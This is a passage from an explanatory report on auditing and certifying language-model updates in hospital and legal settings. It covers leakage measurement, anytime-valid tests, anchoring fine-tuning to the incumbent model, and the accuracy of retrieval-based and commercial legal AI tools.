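1. The developer writes down the scope of the update, such as "questions about metformin or products that contain it". The scope can be a fixed rule, a description that a named language model applies to each question, or a score with a fixed cut-off.
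2. Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the scope. Anyone can later check the text against the hash, so the developer can't quietly rewrite it.
3. The developer trains the candidate.
4. The hospital runs both models on the same stream of questions. For each question outside the scope, a program records whether the two answers differ. Nobody has to know which answer is right.
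5. The hospital certifies the update once the evidence shows that changes are rarer than an agreed limit. If the evidence never shows this, the hospital keeps the incumbent.

The hash prevents a developer from choosing the scope after training to cover exactly the answers that changed, and then reporting that nothing else did.

To define leakage formally, let *x* be a question drawn at random from the traffic and *E* the declared scope. Let Δ(*x*) be 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 if they agree. Leakage is the probability of a change, given that the question is outside the scope:

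λ = P(Δ(*x*) = 1 | *x* is not in *E*)

A developer could reduce leakage to zero by declaring every question in scope, so each certificate should also state *m*, the share of traffic that the scope covers. If λᵢₙ is the share of answers that change inside the scope, the share that changes over all traffic is

φ = *m* × λᵢₙ + (1 − *m*) × λ

Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on medical examination questions. Medical questions, the declared scope of the update, made up 18.4% of the traffic. The update changed 22.1% of the answers inside the scope and 9.9% of the answers outside it, so φ, the share of all answers that changed, is 0.184 × 0.221 + 0.816 × 0.099, or about 12%. Two thirds of the changed answers were outside the scope.

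A changed answer outside the declared scope counts as leakage even if it is an improvement. If the developer declares only questions that contain the word "metformin", a properly corrected answer about Janumet, which contains metformin, counts against the update. The scope should therefore include the dependent questions that a pharmacist lists before the update. A certificate also does not show that the correction is right, so an update that taught the model a limit of 50 instead of 30 could pass.

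### Why other checks cannot replace it

A limit on total change would reject useful updates. One of Usama and Qadir's updates taught the Qwen model to file science and technology news under Business. Its scope covered 8.9% of the traffic, and it changed 23.7% of the answers there. Even with no leakage outside that scope, the updated model would have differed from the original on 2.1% of all questions, so it could not have passed a 2% limit on total change. A looser limit would allow the update but would not control where the changes occurred.

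Accuracy tests have a different weakness, in that newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The medical update raised Qwen's accuracy outside its scope by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong, which means that about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had already seen this in models compressed to save memory. Average accuracy hardly changed, but some right answers became wrong and a similar number of wrong answers became right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which right answers would be lost between successive releases of a model, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice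 questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the two models' probabilities more often improved the prediction. No signal was best for every task and every pair of models, so a hospital cannot rely on low confidence to find the answers that an update has made wrong.

Researchers who edit a model's facts usually test locality on neighbour prompts, questions chosen because they resemble the edited one. These prompts can expose damage close to the edit, but they are not a random sample of what users ask, so a good score does not support claims about the hospital's traffic.

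Two other recent methods do give statistical guarantees, but they test whether an update made a model worse, not where it changed answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents one of them, DISCERN. If two models give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy cannot differ by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. When that share is below 1%, an auditor can certify, without marking any answers, that accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point. When it is higher, experts mark a random sample of the disagreements.

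Balachandran tested DISCERN with a tolerance of one point. When the update was acceptable, 56% of audits needed no expert marking. Harmless updates that changed too many answers to skip marking required a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 when experts also marked answers on which the old and new models agreed. The language models in the tests had at most 1.4 billion weights and only classified text, and the theory does not cover open-ended writing. DISCERN would also approve an update that changed a tenth of a model's legal answers if the gains and losses balanced. It suits questions within the update's scope, where a hospital wants to know whether the changes are improvements.

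In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) test the candidate model on several groups of questions, called slices, which could be divided by language or hospital department. They release the candidate only if there is good evidence that its score has not fallen by more than a set tolerance in any slice. Otherwise the incumbent stays in service.

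Their simulations show why an auditor should not accept "we found no harm" as a certificate. In one of 32 groups, each with 512 examples, the simulated candidate was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. A rule that released the candidate unless a test detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required positive evidence for every group released it in 2.6%. Harm is harder to detect in noisy data, so weaker evidence makes it easier to pass a test that only looks for harm.

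Certifying an update on positive evidence takes many marked examples in every group. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 examples of each digit. They could not certify any update, even those that raised average accuracy. By their formula, 36 examples give a margin of error of about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the tolerance of 0.03. Certifying an update that scored exactly the same as the current model would take about 6,700 examples of each digit.

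### Checking the results while the audit runs

A hospital will want to watch the count of changed answers and stop as soon as it has enough evidence, but ordinary statistical tests are unreliable when used this way. A 95% test has a 5% chance of a false result if the auditor looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance, and every further look adds another chance of error. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with exactly 2% leakage and counted any certificate for a 2% limit as false. An auditor who recalculated an ordinary bound after every five questions eventually gave false certificates to 33% of the updates.

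Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often the auditor checks the results. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain them as a betting game in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. Suppose a sceptic believes that leakage is at least 2%. The auditor starts with $1 and, before each question, bets that the two models will agree, at odds that would be fair if leakage were exactly 2%. An auditor who stakes everything each time multiplies their money by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, when the models agree and loses it all when they differ.

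If the sceptic is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore stop and reject the sceptic's view with 95% confidence, no matter how often they checked the total along the way.

Staking everything is risky because a single changed answer ends the audit. A more cautious auditor picks a value *q* below 2%. Their money is multiplied by (1 − *q*)/0.98 when the models agree and by *q*/0.02 when they differ. If leakage is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is still

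0.98 × (1 − *q*)/0.98 + 0.02 × *q*/0.02 = 1

so the game remains fair. Usama and Qadir's one-sided test puts half the dollar on *q* = 0 and divides the rest equally among nine values from 0.2% to 1.8%. An early change then costs the auditor money but does not ruin them.

### What a certificate costs

An update that changes nothing outside its scope takes the fewest questions to certify. For a 2% limit, the earlier formula for a clean run of *n* questions becomes 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which first holds at *n* = 149. Usama and Qadir prove that valid procedures need about this many questions on average, even if they can stop at any time.

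Their one-sided test takes 172. The half-dollar on *q* = 0 would reach $20 by itself after 183 questions, and the winnings from the other bets bring this forward. The test works only for a limit chosen in advance. Their more flexible method, a confidence sequence, keeps an upper bound on leakage that is valid at every moment and for every limit. With no changes, it certifies 2% as soon as

(*n* + 1) × 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

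which first happens at *n* = 451. The extra factor of *n* + 1 is the price of leaving the limit open.

Most updates change something beyond their target, and the number of questions needed to certify an update rises steeply as leakage approaches the limit. The table gives the median number for a 2% limit in Usama and Qadir's simulations, where the auditor checked after every five questions.

| True leakage | One-sided test | Confidence sequence |
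|---|---|---|
| 0% | 175 | 455 |
| 0.5% | 385 | 910 |
| 1% | 1,070 | 2,340 |
| 1.5% | 5,310 | 10,350 |

In the simulations where leakage was exactly 2%, the one-sided test gave a false certificate 3.3% of the time and the confidence sequence 0.05%.

All these questions are outside the scope and nobody has to mark the answers, so the audit takes computing time but little expert time. However, the questions must be a random sample of the traffic, and the developer must not have used them to train or choose the candidate. A developer who audits four candidates and promotes the best must divide the 5% chance of error among the four. The certificate applies only to the traffic at the time of the audit. If some kinds of question later become up to three times as common, the share of changed answers could triple.

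A 2% limit still allows up to 200 changed answers a day in a hospital system that receives 10,000 out-of-scope questions daily.

### How far ordinary updates spread

Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. They defined a model's decision as the option letter to which it gave the highest probability. They first measured how often an unchanged model makes a different decision when a server groups its questions into different batches. This happened on 0.7% of questions for Qwen and 0.9% for a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion weights.

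They then updated both models with LoRA fine-tuning. The medical update used 2,000 examination questions, the legal update used 2,000 case-law questions, and the news update used 2,000 articles.

| Model and update | Leakage | Share of changed answers that were in scope | Change in accuracy outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points |
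| Qwen, news rule | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 points |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 points |
| Llama, news rule | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 points |

None of these updates could be certified even for a 5% limit. The news rule did the most damage because its training data happened to always list Business as option C and Science and technology as option D. The models partly learned to prefer C to D, and more than 80% of the changed answers outside the scope moved to C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama, still far above random variation.

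For the medical and legal updates, the incumbent model's uncertainty predicted which out-of-scope answers would change much better than the subject of the update did. A language model that judged how well each question fitted the update's scope did about as well as chance at picking out those answers. The updates changed 50% to 60% of the out-of-scope answers where the incumbent's top two options were almost equally likely, and less than 0.5% of those where it was most confident. If a model gives almost equal probability to the old and new limits for a drug, an update on an unrelated subject could therefore switch its answer from one to the other.

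The same thing happens in publicly shared models. Usama and Qadir compared ten public fine-tuned models with the Qwen and Llama models they came from. Between 6% and 14% of answers changed, while average accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One model adapted for Russian gave different answers to 14.1% of the English questions.

### Editing in 400 facts

Corrections to individual facts produced both the best and the worst results. Usama and Qadir took 400 deliberately false facts from the CounterFact benchmark and inserted them into each model by several methods. The gain in the table is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the new answer to a paraphrased question.

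| Method | Qwen: gain | Qwen: leakage | Llama: gain | Llama: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on 400 false facts | 71.4 | 98.1% | 85.7 | 81.3% |
| LoRA on 400 false and 400 true facts | 29.3 | 12.1% | 45.9 | 32.1% |
| MEMIT | 56.0 | 2.4% | 69.1 | 14.2% |
| MEMIT, stronger protection of old facts | not tested | not tested | 73.4 | 7.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.8 | 3.6% | 62.5 | 18.2% |

Fine-tuning on the false facts changed nearly every answer Qwen gave. In each training example, the answer marked correct was one the model had previously treated as false. The model learned the simplest rule that fitted all 400 examples, which was to avoid the answer it would have given before. Its accuracy on questions outside the scope fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

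Mixing in 400 true facts broke this pattern in Qwen and weakened it in Llama, because the models' old answers were now often right. But the models also learned fewer of the new facts. A hospital's list of outdated drug limits also covers only questions that the model gets wrong, so a developer who fine-tunes on that list alone risks teaching the same pattern. Adding drug limits that have not changed should reduce the risk.

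MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which write facts directly into chosen layers, did much better on Qwen, where both were certified for a 5% limit. Neither was certified for that limit on Llama, where AlphaEdit leaked more than MEMIT even though its designers built it to protect existing facts. The test was also favourable, because the researchers inserted all 400 facts in one batch.

### Why some updates leak more than others

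Among all the updates Usama and Qadir trained, leakage rose and fell with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two models on out-of-scope questions. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the incumbent gives an option the probability *p* and the candidate gives it *q*, then

KL = sum over all options of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose the incumbent gives option A 60% and option B 40%. If the candidate gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005 and the answer is still A. If the candidate gives them 45% and 55%, the divergence is about 0.045 and the answer becomes B.

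Usama and Qadir prove that an answer can change only if the divergence on that question is at least *g*²/2, where *g* is the gap between the incumbent's two highest probabilities. In this example *g* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.02. If the incumbent had given A 95% and B 5%, the threshold would be about 0.4, or 20 times as high. Updates therefore mostly change answers the incumbent was already unsure about.

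Usama and Qadir ranked 256 trained variants by average divergence and by leakage, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical order. Earlier evidence for this link was mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) concluded that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance on other tasks. Usama and Qadir measured divergence on the same kind of questions as those whose answers changed, which may explain why their link is stronger.

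Felicio (2026) gives another reason for caution in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. In compressed models, the number of changed decisions was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier varied fourfold between models and texts. Total variation, a simpler measure, tracked the changes almost one to one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so moving from 60/40 to 45/55 gives 0.15.

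The link between divergence and leakage is similarly loose in Usama and Qadir's own data, where variants with an average KL divergence of 0.01 to 0.03 leaked from 1.4% to 5.2%. A developer can use KL divergence to choose which candidates to audit, but the auditor still has to count the changed answers.

### Anchoring the candidate to the incumbent

If leakage follows KL divergence on out-of-scope questions, a developer can train the candidate to keep that divergence small. Usama and Qadir call this anchoring. Training then minimises

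error on the new material + β × average KL divergence on ordinary questions

At each step of LoRA training, the program draws 16 ordinary questions from past traffic and penalises the candidate, with weight β, for moving away from the incumbent's probabilities. Nobody has to mark these questions, because the incumbent's answers serve as the target whether they are right or wrong. The technique is not new, but its earlier users were not trying to certify an update.

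The table compares LoRA updates without anchoring and with anchoring at β = 1. The intended effect, in percentage points, is the gain in accuracy on questions in scope or, for the news rule, the rise in the share of science and technology articles filed under Business.

| Model and update | Leakage: plain | Leakage: anchored | Intended effect: plain | Intended effect: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
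| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
| Qwen, news rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 | +84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama, news rule | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 | +83.9 |

Raising β to 10 brought the Llama medical update down to 2.5%. With a suitable β, all six updates were certified at a 5% limit after 200 to 1,750 questions. The researchers then retrained the models with new random seeds and tested them on about 12,000 questions not used during development. All six updates were certified again.

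On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, not shown in the table, the plain update raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the anchored versions raised it by only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's gain, which was smaller to begin with. Anchoring also removes helpful side effects, such as the 1.1 points that Qwen's medical update had added outside its scope, and it preserves the incumbent model's mistakes.

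The ordinary questions must have the same format as the ones the hospital wants to protect. Anchoring to general chat text left leakage at 8.4% to 30.0%. Multiple-choice questions from unrelated sources worked nearly as well as questions from the same pool. Anchoring also worked for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, anchoring worked only if the training steps were very small. No version of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights reliably qualified for a 5% certificate.

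Training for less time, shrinking the update afterwards and mixing in the incumbent's old answers worked less well. Each left the news rule's leakage too high or removed much of its intended effect.

A hospital could instead keep both models and send only the questions in scope to the candidate. This prevents leakage because the old model answers everything else. But when Usama and Qadir had a language model sort the questions, it recognised only 63% to 77% of those in scope, and the update lost 10% to 25% of its intended effect. For metformin, a search for the drug's brand names might find more of the relevant questions, but it would miss one about "my diabetes tablets".

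### Where the certificates stop

An average can hide a group of questions whose answers an update has mostly changed. Usama and Qadir anchored the update that used only false facts, which reduced its leakage from 98.1% to 5.3% for Qwen and from 81.3% to 7.3% for Llama. But the anchored update still changed 89% to 90% of the answers to neighbour prompts, which are questions about the same kind of fact for other subjects. For an edit to metformin's kidney limits, these might be questions about the kidney limits of other diabetes drugs.

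The neighbour prompts made up only 3.6% of the traffic. Qwen's average was just over the 5% limit, and adding a few more unrelated questions to the pool would have brought it under the limit without improving any answers about the neighbours.

The remedy is to name the important groups in advance and certify each one separately, but this takes much more traffic. An auditor who divides the 5% chance of error among ten groups needs at least 263 questions from each to certify a 2% limit, even if none of the answers change. If one group makes up 1% of the traffic, the auditor must wait for about 26,000 questions in total to collect 263 from that group.

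The bounds certified for successive updates also add up. If each of two updates changes at most 5% of the answers outside its scope, together they may change up to 10% of the answers outside both scopes. After 20 such updates, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees that any answer stayed the same. A hospital that corrected its model monthly would reach that point in less than two years.

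Actual drift can be much smaller than the sum of the bounds. Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates to Qwen in sequence. The bounds for the individual updates added up to 12.0%, but the final model differed from the original on only 4.3% of questions, not counting changes within the four scopes. Comparing the final model directly with the original gave a bound of 5.2%. A hospital can keep its original model and repeat this comparison after each update, although the combined scopes will cover a growing share of the traffic.

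The hardest limit on a certificate is how much an unchanged model's answers vary. A certificate cannot go below this variation, which grows with the length of the answer. The table gives the share of answers outside the update's scope that changed in the Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The anchored models had learned only from multiple-choice questions. For the last two rows, another language model judged whether the substance of an answer had changed, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.

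| Type of answer | Unchanged model, different batches | Plain updates | Anchored updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 0.7–0.9% | 9.5–30.5% | 1.6–5.2% |
| Written answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.2–0.5% | 9.1–35.2% | 1.6–3.4% |
| Final number in a mathematics problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Chat response | 11–21% | 40–51% | 23–36% |

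Certificates for option letters largely carried over to written answers to the same questions. But no update qualified for a chat certificate, even with a 10% limit, and neither did the unchanged model.

Batch-invariant inference would remove the variation in the unchanged model, but it probably would not be enough to certify that an update left chat responses alone. Usama and Qadir also made tiny random changes to the weights while keeping the batches identical. This changed the substance of 23% of Qwen's responses and 28% of Llama's. Almost any update is therefore likely to change many long responses, even on a perfectly repeatable server.

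They suggest that an auditor could either certify only how much more an update changes than a tiny random adjustment does, or reduce each response to the decision it contains and certify that decision. A hospital could take the second approach now by having the system answer "May this patient start metformin?" with yes, no or "ask a doctor". The hospital could then seek a certificate for those answers, but not for the explanations that follow.

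## Keeping facts in a database the model consults

A hospital can also correct a document instead of changing the model's weights. In this approach, called retrieval, the hospital keeps drug labels, notices and guidelines in a searchable store, and a program finds the passages that match each question and gives them to the model. If the FDA changes the limit for metformin, a pharmacist updates the store.

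Containment is easier to check with a database than after a change to the weights. If a question retrieves the same passages before and after the correction, the model receives the same input, and with batch-invariant inference on the same hardware and software it will give the same answer. The hospital can run last month's questions through both versions of the database and list those that retrieve different passages. Some of these will have nothing to do with metformin, because a new entry can push an unrelated passage out of the results, but a pharmacist can review the list.

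### What each entry can record

Retrieval has its clearest advantage on the Record requirement. An entry for the metformin correction might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | Patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take metformin |
| Source | FDA notice of 8 April 2016 |
| Country | United States |
| Applies from | 8 April 2016 |
| Applies until | No end date |
| Replaces | Creatinine limits of 1.5 (men) and 1.4 (women) |
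| Entered and approved by | Two named pharmacists, with dates |

A pharmacist can undo the correction by restoring the previous entry. If the hospital keeps dated copies of the database and the model, an auditor can rerun a question on the system as it was on the day a patient was harmed.

Legal entries need more fields. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source's power to support a legal claim depends on its jurisdiction, date, court, procedural stage and status. A dissenting opinion or an agency's FAQ cannot support the same claim as a controlling statute. An entry for *Chevron* would have to separate the overruled rule of deference from the Clean Air Act holding, which still stands.

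A good record of the store does not show that the model uses it. The metformin correction can fail at four points on its way to a doctor:

1. The pharmacist adds the 2016 notice, but the old label stays in the store, perhaps quoted in a treatment guideline.
2. The search program compares the doctor's question with the stored passages and returns one about a different drug.
3. The model receives the right passage but answers from its weights.
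4. The model cites a passage that does not support what it wrote.

### When the old document remains

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how much an outdated document worsens a model's answers. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, including 87 in medicine and 100 in law. They asked models about each case without any documents and kept the questions that the models answered correctly. Then they asked those questions again, this time supplying one outdated document.

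Even without an instruction to trust the document, 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, those shares rose to 66% and 75%. Designers of retrieval systems often include such an instruction to stop the model from relying on its weights. With this instruction, the losses were largest in medicine, where the Llama model with 70 billion weights lost 91% of its correct answers and the Qwen model with 72 billion lost 85%. In a further test, the newer GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

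The test is harsh because the models saw only the outdated document, and a real search might also return the new one. But *HoH* (2025) found that adding outdated passages to current ones substantially lowered accuracy. Outdated passages alone were more harmful than having no relevant passage.

Printing a date on every document helps little by itself. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 changes with a clear cut-off date and showed models the same old document twice. The prompt first gave a current date on which the document still applied, then a later one on which it did not. Few answers changed. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The large Llama model switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

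"Applies until" may therefore be the most useful field in the old label's entry, if the program shows it to the model. Someone still has to choose the date, and for metformin, the FDA's announcement and the revised leaflets came at different times, so the announcement and the leaflet need separate entries.

Another remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that combined relevance, recency and signs that a document had been replaced. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the share of answers that turned wrong by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. But recency is a poor guide to validity, because a discharge letter from last week may quote the old creatinine limit and a court decision from 1984 may still be binding.

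### Cleaning the store when a document arrives

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, introduced a system called ERASE that looks for outdated facts each time someone adds a document. It stores short statements, each with a history of when it was true or false. With the FDA's notice, it would work as follows:

1. A search program finds the stored facts most similar to the notice, such as "Men with a creatinine of 1.5 should not take metformin".
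2. A language model decides whether the notice supports each fact, contradicts it or does not affect it.
3. If the notice contradicts a fact, the model marks the fact false from that date or rewrites it.
4. The model extracts new facts from the notice and adds them.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on news articles and on simulated conversations in which people changed things such as their jobs and hobbies. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on conversations in which every change was stated explicitly.

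| Times the fact had changed | Ordinary retrieval | Separate facts, no clean-up | ERASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84.4% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| Once | 57.8% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Twice or more | 55.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from splitting documents into separate facts, and the rest came from the clean-up. Results were slightly worse for facts that had never changed, because splitting a text into short statements can distort it.

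ERASE did poorly when a change was only implied. If Bob moves to another company, Jane is no longer his colleague, even if nobody mentions it. On facts with one such change, accuracy was 26.5%, practically the same as without the clean-up. ERASE might therefore mark the old metformin limit as false but leave unchanged a statement about Janumet, which contains metformin. When Li and colleagues examined 30 errors, the most common cause was failing to find the old facts that needed changing. None came from the model inventing a fact during an update.

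Marking a contradicted fact false keeps its history, while rewriting it replaces the entry with a new one. A hospital that has to show what its system contained in 2015 should allow only marking, or keep copies. Li and colleagues warn that a model's mistakes could build up over tens of thousands of updates. But every change is visible, so a pharmacist could approve each one before it takes effect.

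### When the search finds the wrong passage

Search programs usually turn the question and each passage into vectors and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This works badly when many entries differ by one word. In *MedREK*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a question about which drug interacts with clofedanol. An existing system retrieved the entry for camostat, another drug, because the wording was otherwise the same. In the largest batch they examined, 51% of the medical entries had at least one close neighbour of this kind.

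Legal searches can go wrong in the same way. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) describes a query about Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The research tool returned a real order by another judge, probably because the order contained the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was called William Luther.

### When the model has the right passage

A model that receives the right passage may still answer from its weights, as Pinter and Elhadad acknowledged when they recommended keeping facts outside the model. Ahmed and colleagues found little sign of this, as their models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. This is less reassuring if the trials used the same questions as their test of outdated documents, because the models could already answer those correctly and the up-to-date documents only confirmed their answers.

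Models have more trouble using a passage when the answer takes several steps. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion weights, using a search that almost always found the relevant update. On questions that required two steps, the model scored at least 64 points lower than when it read the entire current text. A larger model might do better. With metformin, a model could receive the new limit and still give the wrong answer about Janumet. If a hospital also edits the weights, the model may become worse at choosing between conflicting documents.

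### When the citation does not support the answer

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools that search a legal collection before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers prepared 202 questions, 70 of them about differences between jurisdictions or law that had changed. They registered the questions publicly before the tests, so they could not later select only those the tools got wrong. People with legal expertise marked the answers by hand, and a second marker agreed with the first on 85.4% of a sample.

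The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw on one in three. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search. Lexis+ AI gave accurate and properly supported answers 65% of the time and Westlaw 41%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions.

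Some of the errors involved overruled cases. One answer relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion decision that the Supreme Court has overruled. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the rule in *Casey* but which no court had overturned. LexisNexis's system for flagging bad law gave *Reynolds* a positive mark. A still-valid decision from the 1990s that explains *Chevron* deference would pass the same check. A status field for each document is therefore not enough, because a valid document can contain statements that no longer hold.

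Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing a case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the program wrote the sentence first, then withheld citations to cases flagged as overruled. If so, withholding the citation removed the reader's best clue that the sentence was wrong.

These products have since changed, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still relies on the 2024 results for the error rate of commercial tools. It also mentions a recent federal case over unchecked output from a Westlaw AI tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that researchers publish evaluations of legal AI slowly and that the studies measure different tasks, so their results do not show a trend.

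### A newer test, and errors in the answer key

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the same companies' newer products, which compare the laws of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and took the reference answers from a compilation that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months preparing each year. They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build.

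| System | Accuracy | Share of "yes" cases it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, with the answer key corrected | 92% | 89% | 94% |

The commercial products made opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often. For instance, it wrongly answered that Alaska may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and it cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws that existed.

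STARA records each provision's place in the legal code and attaches the definitions and cross-references it depends on. A language model then assesses the relevance of every provision that passes a keyword filter, not just the few closest matches.

The last row of the table matters for the Reference requirement because many of STARA's apparent errors were laws that the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed. The official compilation listed ten states with programmes that help unemployed people start businesses, and STARA found nine of them plus five more. An auditor who trusted the compilation would have marked those five correct answers wrong.

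Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the commercial products' scores may also be somewhat too low. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query also forced the researchers to cut the background they supplied. Neither problem is likely to account for the full gap of 19 to 25 points.

A second program could check whether each citation supports its sentence, but current models raise many false alarms. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors and took about 15 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same overall count, about six in ten of its warnings were false.

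### Corrections in a side memory

Some knowledge-editing methods use retrieval only for corrections and leave everything else to the original model. An early example is SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022. It keeps corrections in a separate memory, and a classifier decides whether any of them applies to the user's question. If one does, a small second model answers using the correction. Otherwise the original model answers.

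MedREK adapts the idea to medicine and is designed to prevent mix-ups like the one between clofedanol and camostat. It builds the search key for each correction from the subject and the relation, such as "metformin" and "eGFR limit", but not the answer. The same small network processes both the keys and the questions, which makes them easier to match. MedREK applies the closest correction only if it resembles the question more than a learned reference vector does.

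Xia and colleagues tested this with deliberately false corrections, such as replacing biotin with thiamine as the treatment for an enzyme deficiency. The table shows the results after they added 100 corrections at once to Meditron, a medical model with 7 billion weights. RECIPE is an earlier editor with a side memory.

| Method | Corrected question | Paraphrase | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
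| MEMIT (changes the weights) | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| RECIPE | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
| MedREK | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |

MedREK's advantage is largest on paraphrases and unrelated questions. On another set of questions, MedREK's search found the right correction 99.7% of the time, but the model gave the corrected answer only 78.0% of the time.

A side memory also does not automatically satisfy Record. Xia and colleagues store each correction as a few vectors, which a pharmacist cannot read. The hospital would have to keep the original text next to them and show that the vectors came from it.

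### Training a model to look facts up

All these systems add a database to a model that has already learned many facts, so old knowledge remains in the weights. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) try to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start.

A language model first marks the facts in the training text and copies them into a database. Each entry has a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769". In the training text, a query now stands before each fact, followed by the value that the database returns. Training normally penalises the model for every piece of text it predicts badly. Here the penalty leaves out the returned values:

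loss = −sum of log *p*(piece of text, given what came before), over all pieces except returned values

Training therefore doesn't push the model to memorise "15 August 1769" as the reply to its query. The model learns to write the query and continue from the value returned. In use, the program pauses when the model writes a query, looks up the closest entry and inserts the value.

The first version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), compared a model of 382 million weights with LLaMA2-7B, which has about 18 times as many. The models wrote short biographies in one test and completed factual statements in the other.

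| Model | Biography facts that a source supported | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Limited memory model, 382 million weights | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 34.0% | 60.5% |

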